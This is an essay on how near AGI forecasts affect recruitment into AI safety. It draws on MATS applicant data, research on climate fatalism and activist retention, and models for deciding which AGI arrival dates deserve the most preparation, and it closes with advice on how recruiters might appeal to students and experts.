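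The same models also gave researchers something to experiment on. A student today can test an idea on a real model in an afternoon, which the field's first researchers could not do. This kind of work is now popular. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that of 2,203 unique applicants for summer 2026, 1,683 chose the empirical track and 687 chose theory, though applicants could choose more than one track.

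Comparing applications to the theory and empirical tracks doesn't reliably show whether near dates or the chance to run experiments attracted people. Near dates alone should have raised applications to both tracks, while the chance to run experiments should have raised only empirical ones. But under the priority argument, near dates also favor the empirical track. Theory often takes longer to produce results, so someone who expects AGI in five years has a good reason to prefer experiments even if she enjoys both equally.

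AI safety has also become a more respectable career. A graduate who joins the UK's AI Security Institute is a civil servant, which is easier to explain to her parents than working for a small AI safety charity. Comparing countries might help separate the effect of respectability from that of shorter forecasts, because forecasts reach every country at once but only some governments have opened an institute. If applications rose most in the countries with an institute, respectability (or the new jobs) would explain the difference better than shorter forecasts would.

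Nobody has made these comparisons, so we can't say how much of the growth each cause explains. I suspect AI's visible abilities and funded jobs contributed more than shorter forecasts, because the number of new technical groups rose before survey forecasts shortened and rose little afterwards. Many people were probably influenced by all of these at once and couldn't say which one led them into the field.

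### Who is joining

The ages of new recruits could help test the lifetime hypothesis. When AI researchers' forecast for AGI moved from 2060 to 2047, AGI came within the expected lifetimes of people who were roughly 45 to 58 in 2023, assuming they live to about 82. Younger people could already expect to see it, and older people still could not. If the wish to see the outcome motivates people to join, the number of recruits should have risen most among those aged 45 to 58.

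Counts of people in the field do not include age, but there are signs that more experienced people are joining. *New talent is coming to AI safety* is based on interviews with 18 professionals trying to enter the field and 7 people who lead organisations or work on recruitment. The professionals had 15 years of experience on average, and some had more than 30. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs. One organisation reported 670 applications for a single post.

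People with 15 years' experience are typically in their late thirties, too young to fit the prediction, though those with 30 years' experience would fit. They said they were concerned about catastrophe, wanted to use their experience on something important, and felt a sense of responsibility that had grown stronger with parenthood or as their careers matured. The mention of parenthood suggests concern for what happens after one's own death. But five interviewees also pointed to growing public discussion of AI risk and to job losses in government, non-profits and large technology companies. A 50-year-old who has just lost a government job has a good reason to apply whether AGI arrives in 2047 or 2060.

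Most of the interviewees came forward after reading an earlier article on the same subject, so they are not a sample from which we can estimate how common such people are. There is some firmer evidence in the MATS figures. Between summer 2024 and winter 2026, the share of applicants with a doctoral-level education rose from 20% to 28%, while the share with a bachelor's degree as their highest level fell from 44% to 35%. (MATS's written summary describes the opposite trend, and its percentages for summer 2026 add up to only 77% at most, so it is safest to ignore that round.)

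Programmes for senior people have followed. Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists two that she added in November 2026: a paid research placement at Anthropic for established technical leaders, and M3, a fellowship for senior security professionals.

Technical research has also become a smaller share of the work, falling from three quarters of FTEs in the 2022 count to a little over half in 2025. Part of this drop may be because the first count overlooked policy organisations, but the number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar also rose from 45 to more than 300. MATS has remained mostly technical. Of its 126 offers for summer 2026, 107 went to people who had chosen the empirical track and 17 to people who had chosen policy and strategy, with some overlap between tracks.

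### Advice for a short deadline

Short timelines have most clearly changed the advice the field gives. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, from early 2025, advises student organisers to focus on graduate students and skilled researchers who could do something useful within two or three years. It suggests that technically skilled students who can't contribute to safety research within three years consider governance, which takes less time to learn. It also advises organisers who already do valuable research not to give it up to run a club.

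The reasoning is an unusually pure example of the priority argument. Once AI can do nearly all remote jobs, AIs will do the safety research too, and human researchers will be largely obsolete.

One commenter disagreed with the advice, replying that people with little experience had often produced some of the best work in AI safety, and that with only two years to go, undergraduates might be a better choice than graduate students. The strategy itself calls for organisers to write everything down and find successors, partly in case timelines are longer than they think.

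Established AI safety fellowships have not become shorter, although they should have if the whole field were acting on a two-year deadline. ERA, a programme in Cambridge, ran an eight-week winter fellowship in 2026 and has planned a ten-week one for 2027. MATS's fellowship is ten weeks in autumn 2026 and twelve in winter 2027, and three quarters of its summer 2025 fellows won a place on a six-month extension. Some very short programmes have appeared, such as Context Week, a four-day BlueDot experiment to help people understand AI safety and decide how to contribute.

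MATS now runs three fellowships a year instead of two, so someone who misses a round waits about four months for the next one instead of six. This change makes sense if time is short, but with more than 2,000 applicants for about 120 places, MATS would have had good reason to expand even if everyone expected AGI in 2060.

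## When a near date discourages people

A near date may discourage some people, because a disaster two years away can seem too close for anyone to prevent. The lifetime hypothesis predicts the opposite, that people become more willing to work on a danger as its date moves closer. Applications to AI safety programmes did rise as forecasts shortened, but those figures don't count people who heard the same forecasts and gave up.

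### Judging the danger and judging the response

Protection motivation theory, which psychologists developed to explain how people respond to health risks, could explain why a near date discourages some people. *Personal protective behaviors in response to COVID-19* describes two judgements people make about a threat. In the threat appraisal, they consider how likely the danger is to affect them, how bad it would be and how much it frightens them. In the coping appraisal, they consider whether the recommended action works, whether they can do it and how burdensome it would be. According to the theory, people are most likely to protect themselves when the danger seems serious and the action seems effective, manageable and not too burdensome.

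Suppose a student who expected AGI in 2060 reads a convincing forecast that it will arrive in 2029. The danger now seems much more likely to affect her. But she may also doubt that alignment research can succeed in three years, or that she can learn enough in that time to contribute.

Whether she ends up more motivated depends on how the two judgements combine. *A review of health behaviour theories* reports that psychologists originally multiplied them, but the latest version of the theory adds them. Suppose the student rates the threat and her ability to help from 0 to 10, and the forecast moves the threat from 4 to 9 and her ability from 6 to 2. If the ratings multiply, her motivation falls from 24 to 18. If they add, it rises from 10 to 11. The difference matters most for somebody who feels completely helpless, because she has no motivation in the original version, while in the newer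 one enough fear can make up for her helplessness.

Protection motivation theory works best for threats with a known remedy that an individual can carry out. *Expanding protection motivation theory*, which applies the theory to bushfires, cites earlier research in which people's confidence in their own ability most strongly predicted what they intended to do. A student who fears AGI has no course of action as clear as quitting is for a smoker who fears cancer.

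### Why effort can peak at a middle distance

In Steel and König's formula, motivation is expectancy times value, divided by one plus impulsiveness times delay. The formula gives a similar result if expectancy depends on the date of AGI. This example uses the earlier made-up numbers, a value of 100 and an impulsiveness of 0.05. Clara needs three years of training before she can contribute anything. After that, each extra year before AGI adds one percentage point to the chance that her work will help, up to 10%.

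| Years until AGI | Chance that Clara's work helps | Her motivation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 2% | 1.6 |
| 8 | 5% | 3.6 |
| 13 | 10% | 6.1 |
| 25 | 10% | 4.4 |
| 50 | 10% | 2.9 |

Clara is most motivated when AGI is 13 years away, and she is less motivated when it is under about seven years away than when it is 50 years away. Dev, an experienced security engineer, could start tomorrow and has a 10% chance of helping whatever the date. His motivation is 8.7 if AGI is three years away and falls steadily the further away it is. A forecast that AGI is near could therefore discourage newcomers but energise people who already have the skills.

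This example doesn't depend on how long Clara expects to live, and she may not be in despair. If she does need three years of training, she is right that her work would come too late, which is the priority argument again. She would be fatalistic only if she put her chance of helping lower than the evidence supports. Someone who saw her turn down a course could not tell whether she was being fatalistic or had judged her chances correctly.

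### People who think it is too late for the climate

Most research on this kind of discouragement is about climate change. *I have no future* uses "climate doomism" for the belief that it is too late to address climate change and that an apocalyptic breakdown is inevitable.

Estimates of how many people believe this vary widely. Ritchie's *Young people feel like they have no future due to climate change* describes a 2021 survey of young people in which 56% agreed that "humanity is doomed". But Ipsos' *Climate fatalism grips young people worldwide*, which covers 20,000 people in 27 countries, found that only a fifth of those under 35 thought it was too late to fix climate change. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?*, a 2025 survey of 1,431 people, found that 11–12% believed climate action no longer mattered, though respondents guessed that 42% of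 Canadians believed this. Many people probably say "humanity is doomed" to express how bad they feel, and would still agree that cutting emissions is worthwhile.

Ipsos found less of this fatalism among older people. In *Attitudes toward climate change risk among older people*, a study of people aged 50 and over in England, 11.1% were aware of the risk but fatalistic about it. The young will live through more of the damage, so under the lifetime hypothesis they should be the keenest to prevent it. A larger personal stake evidently doesn't protect people from thinking that it is too late. (The young also differ in other ways, such as how much time they spend on social media, where the Canadian survey found more doomers.)

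Fatalists seem to do less. Two international surveys, together covering more than 50,000 people in 48 countries, found that people who thought climate change was unstoppable were less likely to have changed their behaviour or to be willing to pay to address it. This is only a correlation, and people who don't want to pay may find it convenient to believe that paying is useless.

Some fatalists may also be right about their own situation. *Exploring Farmers' Climate Change Perceptions and Adaptation Intentions* describes a group of Austrian farmers who felt very negative about climate change but did not intend to adapt to it. They knew of no measures that would work, or thought the ones they knew of were ineffective or too expensive. They described their farms as small, with little capacity to change. Frightening them more would not have helped, but a cheaper way to protect their crops might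 have.

### Activists who stayed and activists who left

Evidence on whether hopelessness makes committed people leave is more relevant to careers in AI safety. *Why do climate activists stay and why do they leave?* (Castiglione, Waltzer and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 volunteers from climate groups in California, whose average age was 24. Six of the 17 who had left named doomism as an obstacle to staying involved, compared with one of the 18 who were still active.

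A gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. But Castiglione and colleagues compared 61 reasons and obstacles, so one or two such gaps should appear even if the two groups were alike. The same caution applies to their finding that 12 of the 17 who left, but only 6 of the 18 who stayed, said climate anxiety had motivated them. If that difference is real, fear may do more to bring people in than to keep them involved.

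The interviews also show that people can carry on without much hope. One volunteer lost hope and stayed involved for more than a year afterwards. About half of each group said they had acted because it was the right thing to do, whether or not it would succeed. Others left for ordinary reasons, such as a father's cancer.

Gloomy messages have had mixed effects in experiments. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 messages, one of which aimed to arouse negative emotions. That message increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other, but seemed to reduce how much tedious work they did to plant trees. The messages that reduced this work also took the longest to get through, so participants may just have run out of patience. Some of the reductions remained after the researchers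 adjusted for time, though they did not say they had planned this adjustment from the start.

What people are hopeful about also matters. *Hopium or empowering hope?*, which pools earlier studies, found that hope about specific actions was associated with more climate engagement, while hope about climate change in general was only weakly related to it. In the few experiments available, telling people that society could solve the problem had little effect either way, but telling them that their own actions could help looked more promising. If AI safety is similar, showing a discouraged student something she can finish by 2029 would motivate her more than telling her that humanity will probably solve the problem.

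### What happens when a deadline passes

Researchers who survey fatalism ask whether people think it is too late, but seldom ask about a date. Research on climate deadlines addresses dates more directly. In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) concluded that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. News outlets took the early end of this range and reported in headlines that the world had 12 years to avoid catastrophe.

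In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) asked the IPCC to challenge the 2030 deadline openly. They argued that harm from climate change is likely to be gradual and intermittent, with no sudden disaster in 2030. When the expected disaster doesn't arrive on time, people may conclude that scientists cried wolf. They also thought the deadline would alienate people who weren't already worried and tempt governments to extend it, for example by cooling the planet artificially for a while without cutting emissions.

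Some of the best material for the other side comes from the same article, in which Asayama and colleagues credit the 12-year headlines with sparking the school strikes, Extinction Rebellion's civil disobedience, the Green New Deal proposal in the United States and the British parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. Dierickx (2019), in *Climate Deadline or No Climate Deadline?*, asked why anyone would oppose a deadline when the climate movement and international negotiations were already built around a temperature target. He thought the case against a deadline rested on fairly conservative worries about political consequences.

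Neither the benefit nor the harm of the deadline is well established. Greta Thunberg began her school strike in August 2018, two months before the IPCC's report, so the deadline can't have started the strikes, though it may have helped them spread. Asayama and colleagues predicted the cry-wolf effect but offered no survey or experiment to support it, and 2030 is still more than three years away.

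At least one climate deadline has already passed. In 2017, seven prominent figures in climate policy wrote in *Nature* that the Paris Agreement's temperature goals would become almost unattainable if emissions kept rising, or even stayed level, after 2020. When those three years ended, Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) asked what should happen now. Climate volunteers were still working in California in 2022, so the movement survived the missed deadline, though probably few of the volunteers had heard of it.

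The idea of a deadline may fit AI better than it fits climate change. If AGI arrives suddenly, there could be a point after which safety research no longer helps, whereas cutting emissions in 2031 will still prevent some warming. But AGI forecasts are also ranges, and people who remember only the early end will probably see that date pass without AGI, which would make whoever quoted it somewhat less credible.

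### Working on when failure seems likely

The best-known attempt to keep people in AI safety working without much hope is an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published on 1 April 2022. In it, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". Although the title was a joke, he sincerely thought humanity's chances were so poor that doubling them would only take them "from 0% to 0%". He recognised that people find it hard to stay motivated by such a small improvement.

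*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* describes the response Yudkowsky hoped to prevent. People who care about humanity's survival but see no decent chance of it often do nothing, instead of doing whatever would make it most likely. They may give up alignment research and lie in bed depressed, or spend a high salary on short-term pleasures.

Yudkowsky responded by proposing a different goal, helping humanity die with more dignity, which he measured by the logarithm of the odds of survival. On this scale, every doubling of the odds counts equally. Doubling them from 1:9,999 to 2:9,999 adds only about 0.01 percentage points to the chance of survival, but it earns as much dignity as doubling them from 1:3 (a 25% chance) to 2:3 (a 40% chance). In Steel and König's terms, he replaced a goal that had almost no expectancy with one that a good researcher could reasonably expect to reach.

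Readers' own accounts of the essay's effect differ. One wrote that it had brought them to tears. The forum user landfish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, found the phrase "die with dignity" "demotivating and depressing" because it suggests a patient accepting death. landfish preferred "play to your outs", an expression from the card game *Magic: The Gathering* that means working out which cards could still win a losing game and planning for drawing one. Commenters objected that, unlike a card player who knows what is in the deck, someone trying to save humanity may wrongly believe there is only one way to do it and act recklessly.

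landfish also reported that a leading alignment researcher's motivation had suffered from hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail. This is a second-hand report about one unnamed person, and landfish was unsure how large the effect was. These reactions also concern poor odds in general. A near date is only one reason why the odds might seem poor.

Some people keep working despite very low odds of success. In a survey in about 2021, five researchers still at MIRI put the risk from AI at between 66% and 98%. In 2014, Nate Soares reportedly put the chance that anyone would build sufficient safeguards into advanced AI at 5%, and he later became MIRI's executive director. But this is a selection effect, since colleagues who found such numbers unbearable would have left before anyone surveyed them.

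### Abandoned projects, degrees and savings

Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) wrote that she saw people give up promising projects because the projects might not peak until 2029. She said they then spent months looking for something faster and usually found something worse.

She later explained that the 2029 example was hypothetical but inspired by PauseAI. She said some activists there thought that protests and in-person organising took too long, and that the group should try to go viral on social media instead. People who came to her for career advice also told her that a doctorate was obviously ruled out. This is testimony from someone who wants activists to keep organising, and she gave no numbers.

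Elmore thinks these people treat their median date as a deadline. Someone whose median is 2029 believes that AGI is as likely to come after 2029 as before it, and a project that peaks in 2029 may do some good in 2027. Doctoral students can also use the authority and flexible hours of their position to organise other students long before they finish a thesis. Another participant in the discussion estimated that people could have about ten times as much influence in the 2030s if they first built up their skills or an organisation. If so, the slower path is better whenever the chance of having enough time is above 10%.

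A commenter disagreed that dates mostly frighten people, and thought precise forecasts can help those who have a vague sense that disaster is inevitable and that they can only hope for the best. Some forecasts also give later dates than one would expect from the mood at AI companies. Someone who had assumed two years could find "seven years" encouraging.

Near dates have also made some people reconsider their private plans. One person in their twenties who worked in AI safety operations wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that they were reconsidering whether to save for retirement. They also wrote that rapid progress in AI had made them far more committed to AI safety. Unlike the people in Scheffler's doomsday scenario, this person thought the disaster might be preventable. Elmore's impatient activists had not given up on AI safety either, but wanted to do something quicker.

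### Burnout has other causes

In a forum comment, Halle cites a survey of about 80 people whose fields included AI safety and animal welfare. Of these, 68% had difficulty switching off from work, 59% reported burnout and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The burnout would be stronger evidence that near dates wear people out if near dates caused it.

These figures are high, but the comment doesn't compare them with other jobs or break them down by cause. People in animal welfare can burn out without an AGI deadline. People can also consider leaving without doing so. In the California interviews, 14 of the 18 activists who stayed named burnout or overwork as an obstacle, compared with 9 of the 17 who left.

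*What happens after we bring people into AI safety* adds testimony from someone who spent a summer at Constellation, a shared workplace for AI safety organisations, and saw a fair amount of burnout there. A participant in the discussion *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* attributes such problems partly to the strain of thinking about catastrophe every day. Kelly Bene points to job insecurity. Many newcomers join a programme lasting 9 to 12 weeks, or three to five months, and then have to apply for an extension, a grant or a job. Applying several times a year could exhaust people even if they didn't expect AGI until 2060.

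### Who is missing from the growth figures

Applications to MATS kept rising, which would be surprising if near dates discouraged most potential recruits. Discouragement is therefore probably not the dominant effect overall, but it could still be common. The 2,210 applications MATS received for summer 2026 don't show how many people considered applying and decided it was too late, or how many left the field. Other causes of the field's growth could have hidden a large loss.

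If near dates put off people who still need years of training, as the example of Clara and Dev suggests, inexperienced applicants should become a smaller share of the total. The share of MATS applicants with no more than a bachelor's degree fell between summer 2024 and winter 2026, but that compares a summer round with a winter one, and experienced people had other reasons to apply. MATS could learn more by asking people who abandon an application whether they thought they had enough time left to train.

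## What follows for recruiting to AI safety

Someone who abandons an application because she thinks she has too little time to train may be right. Recruiters have to judge whether each person they approach has enough time. The lifetime hypothesis only concerns what people are willing to work on, so recruiters need the priority argument to judge where people would be useful.

### Which dates deserve the most work

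In 2015, almost everyone in AI safety thought AGI was much more likely to take over 20 years than to arrive sooner. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that the field might still be doing too little to prepare for AGI arriving early. He reasoned that we know better what will help if AGI comes soon, and that fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, so an extra year of work tends to achieve more.

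He assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the work people put in. Every doubling then helps equally, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 years of work is as useful as going from 10,000 to 20,000. One extra year is worth about 1/*x*, where *x* is all the work anyone does before the deadline. To compare preparing for AGI within 20 years with preparing for AGI in the 50 years after that, he used a formula that simplifies to

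value of early-date work / value of late-date work = *P* × *N* × *R*

*P* is how likely the early date is compared with the late one. *N* is how relevant present work would be to the early date compared with the late one. *R* is how much total work people will do if AGI comes late, compared with if it comes early. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Cotton-Barratt worked, gave median guesses of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. The product of these medians makes work for the early date about 3.3 times as valuable as work for the late one. But the guesses for *R* ranged from 1.4 to 30, and at 1.4 the product falls to about 0.5, which favours the late date.

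The formula leaves out the effect of current work on how many people join later. Cotton-Barratt's second model includes this effect and assumes that the field grows exponentially until the deadline. In that model, work for the late date is about 50% more valuable. He thought the truth was somewhere between the two models. Recruitment is an obvious case of work that leads to more work, so recruiters should probably give the second model more weight than a researcher would.

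Forecasts have changed a lot since then. Nobody at the February 2026 summit gave AGI a median date later than 2045, so all the respondents would put *P* at 1 or more for the next 20 years. If their other guesses stayed the same, preparing for an early date would be the better choice under both models.

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor reply that this leaves out too much. They compare full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. A later date gives the field time to grow. They estimate that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year, and eight more years at that rate would multiply its size by two to six. They add that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is a good one. Taylor guessed that this future would be 29% better if automation came in 2035 rather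 than 2027, and MacAskill guessed 54%, mainly because a sudden change in 2027 would make it easier for a few people to seize power.

On those figures, someone should prepare for 2027 only if she could reduce the risk of takeover by 1.3 to 1.5 times as much by doing so as by preparing for 2035. The figures are fragile, and MacAskill and Taylor admit that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. Their advice for particular groups seems more reliable. People who know the field and can start immediately should probably prepare for an early date. Funders should prepare for a date closer to 2035, because large sums are hard to spend well until there are enough trained people to hire. Outreach to students is worth much less if the date is 2027.

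Toby Ord argues against planning for any single date. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he gives a median of 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years, which leaves about a 10% chance that it arrives after every adult now alive is dead. But by this forecast, a 62-year-old who expects to live to 85 has a better than even chance of seeing it, so she would have a reason to work on AI safety even if she cared only about her own lifetime.

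A wide range of possible arrival dates for transformative AI also makes slow projects look better. Ord gives a one in five chance that it arrives within five years, which is about how long a book takes to have much effect. A new book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have, though he once thought it was too late to write another. When someone's best option would take five to ten years to have an effect, he guesses that it is still the best about half the time once AI timelines are taken into account. He suspects that people working on AI undervalue slow options such as completing a PhD, making a major career change and training promising students.

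Whether they do depends heavily on how much more an early year of work is worth. *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) illustrates this with a woman who can either start a policy job in January 2027 or first take a two-year master's degree that would make her 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036. If AI transforms the world at the end of 2033, both plans achieve the same amount, because five years of work at 1.4 times her original effectiveness equal seven years without the degree.

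tlevin then spreads the important decisions over time, with 15% of them before 2029 and 45% from 2029 to 2036. Starting at once scores 15 + 45 = 60, and the degree scores 1.4 × 45 = 63. (Decisions after 2036 don't matter here, because the degree no longer helps.) But if work before 2029 counts three times as much, because fewer people are doing it and its targets are clearer, starting at once scores 90 and the degree still scores 63. Any multiplier above 1.2 is enough to reverse the answer. tlevin chose three by adapting an internal survey on a slightly different question, and says that the number may be totally wrong.

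People with the same forecast for AGI may also need to plan for different dates. According to Delaney's *What timelines to act on*, policy work inside AI companies can matter even if AGI comes very soon, and work with the US government matters at almost any date. Policy work in China or in middle-sized powers needs more time, as do building a career and enlarging the AI safety community. So employees of leading AI companies should concentrate on very early dates, and high-school students on later ones.

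Delaney leans towards planning for a date by which AGI has only a 30% chance of arriving. One reason is that people who prepared for an early date can change their plans if it passes, but those who prepared for a late date can't get the time back if AGI arrives sooner. He also thinks the right date depends on how dangerous AI is. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may see most of the danger in AGI arriving unusually early, while someone who thinks it is nearly certain may see real hope only if AGI arrives late.

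### A student and an expert

A student and an expert might need different plans. As a made-up example, suppose AGI comes either in 4 years, with 2,000 people working on safety, or in 20 years, with 20,000. Suppose also that each useful year of one person's work is worth one divided by the number of people working on safety. The student needs three years of training, and the expert can start today.

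If AGI comes in 4 years, the student has one useful year and contributes 1/2,000, or 0.0005. If it comes in 20, she has 17 useful years and contributes 17/20,000, or 0.00085. The expert contributes 4/2,000, or 0.002, in the first case and 20/20,000, or 0.001, in the second. The student therefore does more good if AGI comes late than if it comes early, while the opposite is true of the expert.

Nobody knows which case is real, so a recruiter has to weight each by its probability.

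| Chance that AGI takes 4 years rather than 20 | Student's expected contribution | Expert's expected contribution | One expert is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.00082 | 0.0011 | 1.3 students |
| 50% | 0.00068 | 0.0015 | 2.2 students |
| 90% | 0.00054 | 0.0019 | 3.6 students |

An expert is always worth more than a student but is also harder to recruit. If a programme could recruit three students for the cost of one expert, it should choose the students unless it thinks the early case is more than about 76% likely.

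The weighting also determines which case each of them should prepare for. Most of the expert's expected contribution comes from the early case if its probability exceeds a third, but for the student the probability must exceed 63%. Between those probabilities, they should prepare for different dates even though they agree on the forecast, which is Delaney's point.

The example assumes that the student is as good as the expert once she has trained, that every useful year is equally productive and that the number of people at work stays constant in each case. It also divides by the number of people at work, whereas Cotton-Barratt's rule divides by all the work done before the deadline. If AGI is early, 2,000 people work for 4 years, a total of 8,000 years. If it is late, 20,000 people work for 20 years, a total of 400,000. Under that rule, the student adds 0.000125 in the early case and about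 0.00004 in the late one, so she does more good in the early case even though she has only one useful year.

More realistically, the field would take the whole 20 years to grow from 2,000 people to 20,000. At a steady growth rate, the total would be about 156,000 years of work, and the student would add about 0.00011 in the late case, nearly the same as in the early one. So the claim that students should prepare for late dates is less secure than it seemed in the simple version. The expert does better in the early case under all of these assumptions.

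Later AI systems may also do some of the student's work for her. *Which questions can't we punt?* proposes that if a piece of research has a 50% chance of becoming unnecessary for this reason, the field should put half as much total work into it. If that 50% chance applied to all 17 of the student's useful years in the late case, their value in the simple version would fall from 0.00085 to about 0.00043, below what she adds in the early case.

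Suppose an older expert will retire in 8 years. She still contributes 0.002 if AGI comes in 4 years, but only 8/20,000, or 0.0004, if it comes in 20. She therefore has a stronger reason than a younger expert to focus on scenarios in which AGI comes soon, even if she cares just as much about what happens after her death. A survey that found older people in AI safety working mostly on such scenarios would not confirm the lifetime hypothesis, because their shorter remaining careers would explain the same pattern.

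The safest conclusion for recruiters is that people who can contribute quickly, including experienced people in their fifties and sixties, deserve the most effort. Students are still worth recruiting unless AGI is very likely to come within a few years. The calculation doesn't require recruits to expect AGI soon themselves. A security engineer who expects AGI in 2080 can protect an AI company's computers in 2027 as well as one who expects it in 2029.

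### "It will happen in your lifetime"

The experiments on making dangers seem nearer give recruiters little reason to start with a date for advanced AI when talking to these people, but many have done so. Toner recalls that before ChatGPT, people with short timelines said advanced AI might well arrive "within our lifetimes", so preparations should start immediately.

One commenter in an online discussion reported that this wording works better than a number. Many laypeople didn't believe that AGI would arrive in some stated number of years, because the number sounded too small. When the commenter said instead that computers were about 40 years old and that, at this rate of progress, AGI would almost certainly come in the listener's lifetime, they became convinced that AI safety was worth worrying about. (Electronic computers are closer to 80 years old, but this doesn't affect the commenter's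 report of how people reacted.)

The lifetime hypothesis could explain this, but so could the fact that "in your lifetime" is easier to believe than "in eight years". For a 25-year-old, "in your lifetime" allows AGI to arrive at any time in the next 50 or 60 years. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, too, the only forecast that raised worry about jobs by itself was the latest one, 2060. The commenter didn't say how many people changed their minds, or claim that anybody changed careers.

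A recruiter could separate the two explanations by telling some 25-year-olds that AGI will probably arrive "before 2080" and others that it will probably arrive "in your lifetime". The claims are about equally believable because they cover roughly the same period. If more people signed up after hearing the second, that would be evidence that their own lifespan matters to them.

*Humanity isn't remotely longtermist* makes the stronger claim that people usually barely care about possibilities even 20 years away. The evidence is again one author's report of conversations, in which people who began by saying AGI wouldn't kill anyone often turned out to think it wouldn't arrive in their lifetimes. The author recommends telling them that many experts expect AGI soon and many others expect it later, so it might well be soon. But if people really didn't care about anything more than 20 years away,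 a young person could hear that AGI was coming in her lifetime and still not care.

The lifetime appeal will probably work best on young people who already take AGI seriously. It gives a 75-year-old a reason to leave the problem to others, unless the recruiter also mentions the person's grandchildren. Much shorter timelines can repel people too. A commenter on *Neel Nanda's Quick takes* had been interested in AGI for at least as long as in effective altruism, but felt "unnerved" by talk of AGI within two years and found that arguing about it felt like trying to reason with someone in a manic state.

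### Future generations

AI safety groups could recruit without relying on AGI arriving soon by appealing to the interests of everyone who will live after us. Longtermists, who think improving the very long-term future is among the most important things we can do, often make this argument. It works equally well whether AGI arrives in 2035 or 2135, since nearly all the people it concerns would be born after either date.

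Many people aren't moved by arguments about the far future. Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, observes that many care only about the near future, or about themselves and their communities, and looks for other reasons they might have to help prevent catastrophes. The legacy experiments suggest that people give somewhat more when asked to think about those who will come after them, but the sums involved were only a few dollars.

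Some people have changed careers after reading this kind of argument. Ord says many people working on the biggest risks have told him that his book *The Precipice*, about threats to humanity's long-term future, inspired them to do so. This is better evidence than a donation because they took the jobs. But readers who were unmoved would seldom tell Ord, so we can't infer how often the book has this effect.

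A commenter on *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist* wrote that people ignore the distant future because they can't see how their choices affect it, and would care more if someone showed them. The author agreed but thought this would be hard to do for AI safety, since serious people disagree about whether to slow development down or to build defences faster. A recruiter who talks about future generations should therefore also describe a particular job and how it might help. Talking about future generations may suit parents, older professionals and people who already like moral philosophy, but it may put off those who think that worrying about the year 3000 means neglecting people who need help now.

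### Harm from systems that already exist

Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, thought recruiters could often make their case without mentioning AGI. In *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, Brundage (2022) wrote that many existing AI abilities were frightening enough to persuade a graduate student or a policymaker that the technology needed careful management. At most, a recruiter might ask the listener to imagine the same system several times better or cheaper.

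In *Case for AI safety*, Chen (2024) writes that he found AGI hard to take seriously until he heard how someone might trick a capable public chatbot into helping to develop biological weapons. That danger required only a better version of existing software and a person with bad intentions, and he already knew such people existed. The surveys by Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that the public responds more to concerns about jobs and children than to extinction, though they didn't test whether anyone would take a job in the field.

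Tan (2020), in *Can we convince people to work on AI safety*, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum whether recruiters needed to argue that AGI would come this century. Someone working on AI risk had told Tan that recruiters didn't need to. Tan had also interviewed a leading AI professor in the Philippines who expected AGI to come later, but wanted to make AI models easier to explain and to train them with less computing power. The first interest might help AI safety, but Tan wasn't sure about the second.

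One answer to Tan listed reasons that don't depend on a forecast: AGI might come this century even if it probably won't, and will probably come eventually; it could cause extinction; preparation will take a lot of research and policy work; and very few people were doing that work. The respondent saw this list as a fallback, because they still thought they could persuade most people that there was a significant chance of AGI this century.

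The other answer quoted the researcher Andrew Critch, who warned of a drawback to this approach. He said that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known research agenda, makes sense even to someone who thinks extinction risk is ridiculous. This makes it easy to recruit people to such research, but they may have no interest in preventing extinction. He added that people worried about extinction started using "AI safety" as a euphemism for it around 2015, when such worries were harder to discuss, and that this later caused confusion. Some of them would say, for example, that stopping self-driving cars from crashing wasn't really AI safety.

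How much this matters depends on the job. If the Filipino professor finds a better way to explain a model's decisions, others can use it to check models for dangerous plans, whatever he thinks about AGI. But if he had to choose which risks a laboratory should study, his views on AGI would affect the choice. An appeal to present harm could attract many machine learning researchers, lawyers and civil servants who would be put off by talk of AGI. It could also deter people who want to work on the largest possible danger and see chatbots' mistakes as a distraction.

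### Interesting research

Researchers often recruit doctoral students just by describing a good problem. Fusion laboratories do much the same, and AI safety now has enough interesting work to recruit this way too. A student who joins for the experiments is less likely to leave when the forecast changes.

Someone who joined because neural networks are fascinating may still leave for an equally fascinating job making them more powerful, probably at a higher salary. Appealing to people's interest in the work also doesn't help fill the less interesting jobs the field needs, such as running offices and organising visas.

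A related worry is that AI safety's growing prestige attracts people who want status. A commenter on *An argument for focusing on making AI go well* said some were already joining for this reason, and asked people not to join unless they genuinely wanted to do good. The commenter didn't trust status-seekers to do the right thing when it meant losing their peers' respect. The commenter's example of someone who faced that kind of choice was Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. This is a good reason to choose carefully who decides whether a model is safe to release, but demanding the same devotion from everyone who writes software for experiments would be excessive.

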